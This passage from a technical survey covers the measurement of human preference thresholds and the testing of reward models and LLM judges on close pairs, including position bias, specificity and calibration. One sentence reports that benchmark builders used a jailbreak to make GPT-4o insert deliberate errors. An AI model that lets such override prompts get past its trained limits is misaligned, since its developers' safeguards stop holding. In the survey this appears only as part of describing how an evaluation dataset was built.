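Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. A pilot that small can show that a difference is large, but it can't measure a small one. If 28 of 50 raters choose the first output, the estimate is 56%, with a 95% interval from roughly 42% to 70%. The required sample could be as few as 66 judgments, or there could be no difference to find. It is safer to decide in advance what margin would matter and choose a sample size that can detect it.

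The rule also assumes independent judgments. Judgments by the same rater can be correlated, for example if one chatbot writes longer answers and some raters always prefer those. If each rater makes m judgments and any two judgments by the same rater have a correlation ρ, the variance of the share grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 15 judgments per rater and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor is 1.7 and the number of judgments required rises from 731 to about 1,240. Recruiting new raters helps more than collecting more judgments from the same ones, because individual preferences average out only across raters.

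Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments, six (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among these six was 0.072, which takes 506 judgments to detect reliably. The median across all 34 was 0.321, which takes 26. With so few pairs, the data are compatible with a true share from about 8% to 34%. The 17.6% figure may also be too low for model pairs in general, because Lee found that pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes and so were more likely to reach the minimum of 200.

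Ties were more common where margins were small. The median tie rate was 21.1% among pairs with margins of 0.10 or less and 11.4% among all well-sampled pairs. Both tie models from the previous section predict this pattern, which suggests that many of these near-even results reflect some indifference among voters.

Lee reports margins of 0.10 or less for 14.2% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and for 41% of model pairs on a platform for generated code. These percentages are harder to interpret because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten judgments. With ten judgments, chance alone typically moves the share favoring one side by 16 points, so some apparent near-ties are probably large differences, and some real near-ties will look like clear wins.

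None of these margins is a discrimination threshold for single outputs, because nearly every vote on an Arena pair came from a different prompt. Each margin is an average over thousands of possible prompts. A model could win 56% of votes because each of its answers is slightly better, or because everyone prefers its answers to 12% of the prompts and the votes on the rest split evenly. In the second case, raters easily identify the better answer when there is one. Only repeated judgments of the same pair of outputs can distinguish these cases.

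### Shared indifference and opposed preferences

Repeated judgments by the same raters are also needed when the votes on a single pair split 50–50. The raters may have no preference, or half may strongly prefer one output and half the other. The margin is zero in both cases, but the difference between the outputs is below every rater's threshold in the first case and above every rater's threshold in the second.

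The difference shows up in how often raters agree with themselves. Let p be the probability that a particular rater chooses the first output. Averaging the earlier formula over raters gives a simple result:

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of p across raters

| Raters | Votes | Two raters agree | A rater repeats her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose at random | 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
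| Half favour each output 80% of the time | 50–50 | 50% | 68% |
| Half always choose each output | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Under Lee's rule, it takes about 81 raters, each judging the pair twice, to tell the second row from the first. That sample is small compared with the one needed to detect a small margin, but standard preference datasets almost never have the same rater judge a pair twice, so researchers have had to rely on weaker evidence.

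How strongly annotators say they prefer a response is one clue to whether their preferences are opposed. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. It counted preferences as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures include pairs that one person strongly prefers one way and another slightly prefers the other way. The clearest candidates for opposed preferences are the pairs with significant preferences on both sides, which make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

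Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, the responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift are 356 and 53 words long, and people could sincerely prefer either. Other common causes were formatting and prompts that allowed more than one interpretation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. Their evidence shows that people had plausible reasons to disagree, but not that a given annotator would take the same side if asked again later, and the retest results for "much better" judgments suggest that some would not.

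Ties also give evidence of which differences raters can detect. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas. Two annotators gave exactly the same answer in 44.0% of cases and chose opposite sides in 10.0%. In the remaining 46%, one saw a tie and the other had a preference. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether there was any difference worth mentioning, which a dataset that reported only the 44% would hide. The 10% is not comparable with the 39% from MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair and so more chances for two of them to choose opposite sides.

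Common agreement statistics can't separate the two cases either. Cohen's κ is 0 when annotators agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted version of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, but raters who choose at random and raters with fixed, opposing preferences can both produce low values. Asking raters to explain their choices may help distinguish the two. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters judge each of 400 pairs of replies to people with dementia. Agreement was lower when the systems were close in quality, with a κ of 0.43 in one such comparison. The raters' written explanations showed that they had different priorities, so near-even votes between similar systems came at least partly from disagreement about what good care is.

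Reading behaviour, by contrast, suggests that some disagreement comes from indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators moved through the two responses before choosing. Those who went back and forth at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often, and the study interprets this rereading as a sign of indecision. Annotators with firm but opposed tastes would have less reason to hesitate. The link between rereading and disagreement is only a correlation, though, and long or difficult texts could cause both.

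### Preferences that form while the rater answers

The measurements so far assume that a rater has a preference and reports it with noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption often fails. They borrow two ideas from research on opinion surveys and decision-making. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone who has no opinion and answers only because they were asked. A "constructed preference" is one formed on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so the answer can change with the wording or the occasion.

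Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, an existing dataset of people's conversations with language models and their ratings of them. They found 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person saw the greeting "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency, the sample provides little evidence of how common inconsistency is.

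PluriHarms, in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, shows how much one person's ratings can differ between prompts with the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 281 cases, one person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. However, there were only three pairs, and readers may find real differences between the prompts in each. Separate ratings also pick up changes in how strictly a person uses the scale, as the previous section explained, so side-by-side comparisons might be more stable.

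Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, both halves should have the same average. But the difference could have other causes, such as people who take the task less seriously leaving more ratings near the bottom of the scale.

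A rater's explanation of a choice doesn't show whether the rater had a preference before being asked to explain it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an accurate answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this participant praised it as specific and accurate.

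Wu's experiment gives a good reason not to accept a fluent justification as evidence of a stable preference, but it does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The justification page showed only one response, so participants had to remember the other, and a person can pick the better of two outputs quite reliably but remember poorly which one it was. Wu also did not ask participants to make the same choice again. Some participants who did not report the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

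Non-attitudes and constructed preferences affect a measured threshold in different ways. Non-attitudes are random answers that no improvement in quality will change. If a share q of the answers are random, the rate of correct choices becomes

q/2 + (1 − q) · σ(d)

where d is the utility difference. When a fifth of the answers are random, the 75% point moves from 1.10 to about 1.47. When half or more are random, the curve never reaches 75%, and there is no threshold to report, however large the difference between the outputs. Pairs with an obvious winner help to detect this, because the curve will level off well below 100% on them.

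Constructed preferences, which raters form while answering, shift the curve sideways. Suppose one version of the instructions makes raters think about completeness, which adds one unit of utility to the more detailed output, and another makes them think about brevity, which subtracts one. The slope is the same under both versions, so raters are equally sensitive to quality. If the more detailed output is the better one and an experimenter pools the two sets of answers, the 75% point comes out at 1.35 instead of 1.10 because the pool mixes answers to two different questions.

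Clearer instructions can make raters agree considerably more often. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three experts compare each pair of answers from models that process images and text. After its developers clarified the instructions, the experts' agreement rate rose from 0.63 to 0.75. They probably began to apply the same criteria rather than becoming more perceptive.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a preference someone expresses in 75% of contexts can be worth training on as a weak preference. A threshold that varies with context can likewise still be useful if it is treated as a property of certain raters answering a certain question in a certain format. To test how far it generalizes, an experimenter can run the trial-summary test with two wordings of the instructions and fit a curve to each. If the two thresholds differ by more than their uncertainty can explain, the result is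 best reported as a range, together with both wordings.

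## How to test reward models and LLM judges on close pairs

Asking a human rater the same question twice shows how noisy her choices are, but this doesn't help with an ordinary reward model, which gives the same text the same score every time. The model will almost certainly score one of the two trial summaries higher, whether or not the word "probably" matters. Testers therefore need to check whether it scores slightly better outputs above slightly worse ones, and whether it gives equally good outputs nearly equal scores. LLM judges need the same checks. Because they usually read the two outputs together, their verdicts can also depend on which output comes first.

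### Accuracy by size of difference

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model or judge favours the better output. An accuracy of 90% could mean occasional errors on all kinds of pairs, or perfect verdicts on the easiest 80% and guesses on the rest. To distinguish these cases, testers have to report accuracy separately for pairs with large and small differences in quality.

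*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLM judges on pairs of answers that differed by a known amount. The researchers wrote ten tasks with five requirements each. For each task they built a series of answers, each meeting all the requirements the previous one met and at least one more, so each was better by construction. When two answers differed by one requirement, Llama 3.1 8B chose the better one 61% of the time, Qwen2.5 32B 94% and Qwen2.5 14B 100%. All three reached 100% when the answers differed by five requirements. These are small, older models and ten tasks are few, but the design shows how accuracy depends on the size of the difference.

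Developers who have graded human labels can draw a similar curve for a reward model by separating the "much better" pairs from the "slightly better" ones. The result is hard to interpret because the labels on close pairs are themselves unreliable. If raters choose the better output 55% of the time, as in the earlier example with a utility gap of 0.2, a reward model that orders a share D of such pairs correctly will agree with single votes at a rate of

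0.55 · D + 0.45 · (1 − D)

If the human labels are right on only 55% of close pairs, a perfect reward model scores 55%, one that is right on 90% of the pairs scores 54%, and one that guesses scores 50%. Low accuracy on "slightly better" pairs is therefore weak evidence against a reward model. To get more reliable labels, testers can collect many votes on each pair or use pairs where the better output is known without votes.

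### Subtle errors and attractive formatting

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) took the second approach. In its opening example, one answer correctly explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Another wrongly says "entanglement" but is otherwise identical. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which counts as a success despite the tiny gap. A third answer repeated the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66, higher than the correct answer.

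To build the benchmark's chat pairs, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer factual questions, then used a jailbreak (a prompt that overrides a model's training) to make it insert errors. Human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled many GPT-4o answers to each problem, checked them against known solutions or with automated tests, and kept a correct and an incorrect one. In the benchmark's safety pairs, one answer typically refuses a request and the other complies, so these pairs are not close.

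Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. "Normal" accuracy is measured on pairs in which both answers have the same style. In "easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" pairs the incorrect answer does.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, report that some reward models' accuracy falls from above 90% on easy pairs to below 50% on hard ones, and they attribute this to limited robustness to subtle differences in content. However, the easy and hard pairs contain the same errors and differ only in which response has which style, so the fall measures how strongly style influences the scores.

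The curve from the first section, which separates sensitivity from bias, gives a rough size for each effect. Suppose the error lowers the log-odds of choosing the wrong answer by a, and a more elaborate style raises the log-odds of choosing the answer that has it by b. Accuracy should then be σ(a + b) on easy pairs, σ(a) on normal pairs and σ(a − b) on hard pairs. In the table, a is the log-odds of normal accuracy, and b is half the difference between the log-odds of easy and hard accuracy.

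| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content (a) | Style (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (2024) | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.94 | 0.81 |

In the two older models, style slightly outweighs a factual error, so accuracy on hard pairs falls below 50%. The newer Skywork model is nearly three times as sensitive to content as its predecessor, while its style bias is only about a quarter smaller. Most of its improvement on hard pairs therefore seems to come from detecting errors better. A few models favour the plainer style instead. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct shows a slight preference for it, scoring 57.5% on easy pairs and 69.4% on hard ones.

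The overall figures overstate performance on close pairs because they include the safety pairs. The older Skywork model averaged 95.7% on safety across all the style combinations, but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Its accuracy on hard pairs in those two subjects was about 30%.

There is some evidence that accuracy on these pairs predicts how useful a reward model is for training. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models' accuracy on the benchmark with the performance on later tasks of language models trained using them. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the older benchmark RewardBench. With so few reward models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

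### Looking for the differences first

A judge that can be swayed by formatting might do better if it first decided which differences matter. The judge in *RightDiff* first looks for differences, then labels a difference "material" if it affects factual accuracy, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit instruction. Length and decorative formatting are "immaterial" unless the prompt asks for them. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the wrong word would be material and the extra clause would be immaterial.

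During training, the judge gets a reward only if it picks the right output, and the size of the reward depends on how well its list of differences matches a reference list. Extra items add nothing to the reward, so the judge can't do well by listing everything. To focus training on pairs that the judge itself finds close, the developers sampled eight verdicts on each pair from an earlier version of the judge and kept the pairs with two to six correct verdicts.

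The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the judge scored 76.1% on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 72.5% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. *RightDiff* calls its results state of the art, but its comparison omits the newer Skywork model, which averages 92.8% in Jia and colleagues' results.

Jia and colleagues test the idea more cleanly by removing the step from their own judge, an ordinary language model with detailed written guidelines that also lists differences before it chooses its criteria. Without that step, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.8% on the same benchmark and from 91.6% to 88.5% on JudgeBench, which consists mostly of hard reasoning problems. Listing the differences helps, but most of this judge's accuracy doesn't depend on it.

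### Prompts with several correct answers

All of these benchmarks contain only pairs in which one output is better, so they don't penalize a reward model for giving equally good outputs very different scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a set of 102 prompts called Ties. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct answers similar scores.

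Accuracy counts for 60% of the final score and margin for 40%. A reward model passes the accuracy test on a prompt if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one. It passes the margin test if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose the correct answers "red", "green" and "blue" score 5, 4 and 3. If the highest-scoring wrong answer, "brown", scores 0, the reward model passes both tests, because the gap of 3 between "blue" and "brown" exceeds the spread of 2 among the correct answers. If "brown" scores 2, the reward model passes only the accuracy test. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change neither result, which is useful because reward models have very different score scales.

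The newer Skywork model had the highest average on the benchmark, 84.1, but scored 81.2 on Ties, where LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, an LLM judge, scored 90.6. Several versions of the judge that Jia and colleagues built score 99 or more on Ties. Those scores are probably not comparable with the others, because the procedure they describe compares a correct answer only with wrong ones, so it does not appear to test whether the judge rates correct answers alike.

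Viswanathan and colleagues object that the margin test allows a lot of arbitrary preference. In the example, "red" can score 2 points more than "blue" without penalty, as long as "brown" scores far enough below. A training algorithm that rewards answers for scoring above average would still push the language model towards "red".

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues therefore score every pair of answers separately. They choose a tolerance ε and treat any reward gap no larger than ε as a tie. If r is the reward and u is the true quality, then

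discriminative ability = P(r(A) > r(B) + ε, given u(A) > u(B))

specificity = P(|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ ε, given u(A) = u(B))

For example, given the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the reward model ArmoRM gave the following scores to six correct answers and two wrong ones.

| Answer | Correct? | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | 0.048 |
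| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | 0.042 |
| Robert Farah | yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | no | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | no | 0.031 |

The answers form 12 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong name. With a tolerance of 0.008, the correct name wins seven of these. Djokovic, Halep and Strýcová each beat both wrong names, Hsieh beats only Hingis, and Farah and Cabal beat neither. Discriminative ability is therefore 7/12, or 58%.

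There are also 16 pairs of supposedly equal answers, 15 of correct names and one of wrong names. Only three pairs have gaps within the tolerance: Strýcová and Hsieh, Farah and Cabal, and Sock and Hingis. So specificity is 3/16, or 19%.

Both figures depend heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 8/12 (67%) | 1/16 (6%) |
| 0.008 | 7/12 (58%) | 3/16 (19%) |
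| 0.020 | 4/12 (33%) | 8/16 (50%) |

With a larger tolerance, more gaps count as ties, whether or not they should, so a discriminative ability score means little unless it is reported with its specificity and tolerance.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four widely used reward models on the Ties prompts. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at about a tenth of the spread. The last two columns give the original accuracy and margin tests for comparison.

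| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Accuracy test | Margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

Skywork V1 almost always scores a correct answer clearly above a wrong one, but for 57.6% of the pairs that should be equal, its scores differ by more than the tolerance. A reward model whose scores were uniformly random over the whole range would have a specificity of about 19%, so all four models do give equal answers somewhat similar scores, though still far from equal ones.

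Even a reward model that never misorders two unequal answers can have low specificity. Suppose one scores good answers around 1 and bad answers around 0, with an error anywhere between −½ and ½. Every good answer beats every bad one. Two equally good answers, however, differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)². The two measures are then

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)²

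With a tolerance of 0.1, these are 99.5% and 19%. A tolerance of ⅔ gives the best average, with 78% and 89%. No tolerance brings both to 100%, and Viswanathan and colleagues use this result to argue for grouping similar scores before training.

### Whether correct answers are equally good

Viswanathan and colleagues treat all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They argue that people should usually, on average, like correct answers equally, and that when they don't, it is because of personal context, a particular reading of the question or a bias.

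This is questionable even for the Wimbledon prompt. Someone who asks for "a winner at Wimbledon" may well expect a singles champion, and so may find "Novak Djokovic" more helpful than "Robert Farah". That reading is narrow but reasonable, and a reward model trained on human choices should learn it if most people share it. Wrong answers can also differ in quality, since "Brown" is a better attempt at naming a rainbow colour than "Tuesday".

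If some of these pairs are not really equal, a reward model's specificity score drops when it detects a real difference, and the figures in the table are too low. But a mild preference for singles champions can't explain why Skywork V1 scored Farah below Jack Sock, because Sock is a wrong answer. The assumption that the pairs are equal matters most for score gaps just above the tolerance. Testers could check it by letting raters choose between the correct answers or declare a tie.

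Code allows a stricter test, because a program can check whether two functions always give the same result. Usami and colleagues built 96 items, each with a correct function, an equivalent function written differently, and a faulty one. They restricted the possible inputs so that they could check every one. Three LLM judges then compared the functions in both orders, and all three called the two correct functions a tie every time. Two of the judges, Qwen 3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, also preferred the correct function to the faulty one in at least 95% of comparisons.

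The judges' results are excellent, but the functions came from eight simple templates, and the judges had instructions to ignore style, length and efficiency. Scoring the same functions with a reward model would show whether its specificity is as poor when the functions being compared are certain to be equal.

### Identical outputs

The simplest pair of equally good outputs is the same output shown twice. This pair can't test a reward model that scores outputs separately, since both copies will get the same score. An LLM judge reads the copies side by side and may still choose one. Usami and colleagues call such a choice "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

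A judge that always declares a tie would pass this test, so they also tested accuracy. They used 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, 17 from each of its six subsets. For each prompt, the judge compared two copies of the preferred answer and, separately, the preferred answer with a rejected one of similar length. Two judges, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.6 35B, took both tests under neutral and strict instructions.

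Neither judge ever chose between identical answers. Zero choices in 102 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%, because a judge with that rate would still produce none about 5% of the time (0.971¹⁰² ≈ 0.05). The judges did less well at choosing the preferred answer over the rejected one:

| Judge and instructions | Correct | Tie | Wrong or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
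| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 17 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

The strict instructions couldn't improve a perfect record on identical answers, and they made both judges less accurate. Qwen2.5 gave 48 fewer correct verdicts and 19 fewer wrong ones. That might be acceptable if a wrong choice is much worse than a tie, but a developer who looked only at the identical pairs would miss the drop in accuracy.

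In later runs, the models rarely chose between identical answers. gpt-oss-120b did so in two of 102 trials with neutral instructions, and Qwen3.5 35B never did in 485 trials with either set of instructions. Despite the paper's title, dark current was rare for ordinary text and common only for blank inputs. Llama 3.1 8B always chose one of two empty answers but never chose between two identical answers that contained text. Pooling these trials would have put its rate of choosing between identical answers at 67%.

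The run with 485 prompts also shows how averages can hide weaknesses. Under strict instructions, Qwen3.5 agreed with the benchmark's label in 80% of comparisons overall, but only 38% of those testing precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". These prompts are also among the hardest for reward models. The best model in Malik and colleagues' original results scored 66.3% on them, where guessing would give 25%.

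### Swapping the order

Equally good outputs with different wording are a harder test of position bias than identical outputs, because a judge can recognise identical outputs and declare a tie. In their experiment with five requirements per task, Usami and colleagues also built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and showed each judge every pair in both orders.

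| Judge | Same position both times | Same answer both times | A choice in one order, a tie in the other | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5 | 0 | 21 | 34 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B both expressed a preference in nearly every trial, but Llama's choices depended almost entirely on the answers' position. Qwen2.5 14B chose the same answer in both orders for 27 pairs. Swapping the order can't show whether those choices were mistakes. Qwen may have reacted to irrelevant wording, or one answer may have been slightly better in a way the list of requirements didn't cover.

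Position bias should matter more as the difference in quality shrinks, even if the bias stays the same. Suppose a judge chooses the first output whenever b + q is positive, where b is its bias towards the first position and q is how much better it perceives the first output to be than the second. Swapping the outputs reverses the sign of q. If q is smaller than b in magnitude, the judge chooses the first position both times, but if q is larger, it chooses the output it perceives as better both times.

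The results for Qwen2.5 14B fit this account. Position decided 32 of its 60 equal pairs, but the model made no errors in either order once the answers differed by one requirement. Llama needed a larger difference. If it declared no ties and never chose the worse answer in both orders, its 61% accuracy at a difference of one requirement would mean that position still decided about 78% of pairs. When the answers differed by five requirements, position decided none of Llama's pairs. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from ten tasks, and studies that vary the quality gap more finely would help.

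Jia and colleagues use a judge that compares each pair in both orders and records "Same" if the verdicts conflict. With Qwen3 235B as the judge, the verdicts conflicted for 7.4% of pairs on the benchmark of Liu and colleagues and 20.1% on a set of Chinese user preferences. When they used the judge to train a language model, the rate started at about 30% and rose to 45% by the seventieth training step. They attribute the higher rate to the fact that outputs from a single model are more similar. The prompts also differed, so similarity may not be the whole explanation. Still, a judge that is consistent on benchmark pairs may give conflicting verdicts far more often on the closer pairs used in training.

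## Turning reward gaps into preference probabilities

A specificity score depends on its tolerance, the largest reward gap that counts as a tie. Choosing a sensible tolerance requires knowing how often people prefer the higher-scoring output at a given gap, which can't be determined from the raw scores. Taken literally, Skywork V1's gap between two correct Wimbledon answers implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring one more than 99% of the time, while ArmoRM's gap of 0.053 between Novak Djokovic, a correct answer, and Martina Hingis, a wrong one, implies only 51%.

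### Why the scale is unreliable

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks outputs, so accuracy tests can't detect a wrong scale. In theory, training should produce the right one. If people prefer an output with probability p, the average training loss on that pair is

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

and this is smallest when σ(Δ) equals p. With unlimited judgments, the gap would therefore settle at the log-odds of the human preference. But most pairs have only one judgment, and the loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap grows, however close the pair is. A reward model that partly memorises its training pairs can therefore learn gaps that are much too large.

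Some reward models also use a different scale by design. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was trained on the feedback users give in ordinary chatbot conversations and scores responses from 1 to 4. About half of the same-style pairs in *RM-Bench* had score gaps above 0.2, and the model ranked 87% of these correctly. Its accuracy on all the pairs was 77% or 78%, depending on model size, so its accuracy on the half with smaller gaps must have been roughly 67% to 70%. A gap of 0.2 is informative on this scale but would be tiny for Skywork V1, whose scores for correct Wimbledon answers alone span more than 17 points.

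### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, a developer needs human comparisons that the reward model was not trained on. The developer converts the reward gap for each pair into a predicted probability that people prefer the first output, then groups pairs with similar predictions into bins. A reliability diagram plots the average prediction in each bin against how often people preferred the first output. If the reward model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If it is overconfident, they form a flatter line, because people's choices are closer to 50% than the predictions.

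The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |observed rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, counts each pair twice, once in each order, because the order is arbitrary. This can hide errors on close pairs when predictions are grouped into an odd number of bins. With 15 equal bins, the middle one covers predictions from 46.7% to 53.3%. A pair with a prediction of 52% falls into this bin along with its reversed copy at 48%. The bin's average prediction and observed rate are therefore both exactly 50%, whatever people chose. An even number of bins avoids the problem.

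Small samples, by contrast, make calibration look worse than it is. If a bin contains 100 close pairs with one judgment each, chance alone moves the observed rate by about 4 percentage points on average. Reducing this to 1 point takes about 1,600 pairs.

### Fitting a temperature

The simplest correction divides every gap by a constant T, called the temperature:

P(first preferred) = σ(Δ / T)

The developer chooses the T that makes the held-out human choices most probable. A T above 1 means the original gaps were too large. The correction doesn't change any rankings, but it expresses the discrimination threshold in reward units. The predicted preference reaches 75% when Δ/T equals ln 3, so the threshold is a gap of about 1.10 · T.

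With T = 4, the threshold is a gap of about 4.4. A gap of 1 implies a preference of 56%, which by Lee's rule takes about 680 judgments to detect. For another reward model, with T = 0.5, the threshold is 0.55, and a gap of 1 implies a preference of 88%. Gaps from the two models can be compared only after dividing each by its model's T, which puts them in the same units.

Peng and colleagues fitted a slightly more flexible formula, σ(aΔ + b), to half of the same-style *RM-Bench* pairs and tested it on the other half. Their reward model had an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. Here a corresponds to 1/T. The constant b should be zero when the order of the outputs is arbitrary, because swapping them reverses the sign of Δ and must change P to 1 − P. A nonzero b would imply a preference between two outputs with the same score. It matters little for large gaps, but for close pairs it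 is safer to leave b out.

### Accurate rankings with overconfident close pairs

A single temperature, or a low ECE, can leave close pairs badly calibrated. Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out comparisons with these invented results:

| Reward gap | Pairs | Predicted (T = 1) | Observed | Predicted after fitting T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 62% | 51% | 61% |
| 1 | 100 | 73% | 58% | 71% |
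| 2 | 200 | 88% | 84% | 85% |
| 4 | 600 | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The reward model agrees with people on 86.5% of the comparisons, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 3.5%. On the 200 closest pairs, however, its predictions are too high by 13 percentage points on average. Fitting a temperature to all the comparisons gives a value of about 1.14, which hardly helps, because the 600 easy pairs are already well calibrated and dominate the fit. Fitting only the 200 closest pairs gives a temperature of about 3.7.

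The fitted temperature also puts the 75% threshold too low. With T = 1.14, the predicted threshold is a gap of 1.25, but the observed rates reach 75% at a gap of about 1.6. With enough data, it is better to read the threshold from the observed rates and report calibration on close pairs separately.

### What calibration studies have found

In an early test of calibration at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) plotted their reward models' accuracy against the reward gap and compared it with σ(Δ), the curve for a temperature of 1. The models trained only on helpfulness judgments were "very well calibrated", while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly underconfident.

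Bai and colleagues found good calibration, but their data excluded ties and comparisons in which the crowdworker chose the weakest level of preference. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about the closest pairs.

Recent studies report numbers, but they use different kinds of labels. For example, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped its reward model's ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared these tiers with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

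| Reward model | ECE | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' model | 2.8% | correct or incorrect answer |
| ArmoRM | 8.8% | correct or incorrect answer |
| *RewardUQ*'s models built on Qwen3 0.6B and 4B | below 10% | better answer in RewardBench |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 26.7% | three quality tiers |
| Chen and colleagues' model, basic version | 10.6% | three quality tiers |
| Chen and colleagues' model, trained on tiers | 5.2% | three quality tiers |

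The figures are not comparable across labels. Chen and colleagues' best model also had an advantage, because its training used the same three tiers as the test.

More importantly, none of these figures measures whether the predictions match how people split on a pair. On a benchmark with known answers, a perfect reward model could predict 100% for every pair, including pairs that people find very hard to judge. A low ECE on such a benchmark means that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. That is useful for deciding when to trust the model, but it doesn't indicate whether users would notice a difference.

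*RewardUQ* found that smaller models' predictions cluster around 50% and are slightly overconfident when they are further from 50%. It also attributes the diminishing returns from larger models partly to overconfidence, so increasing model size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

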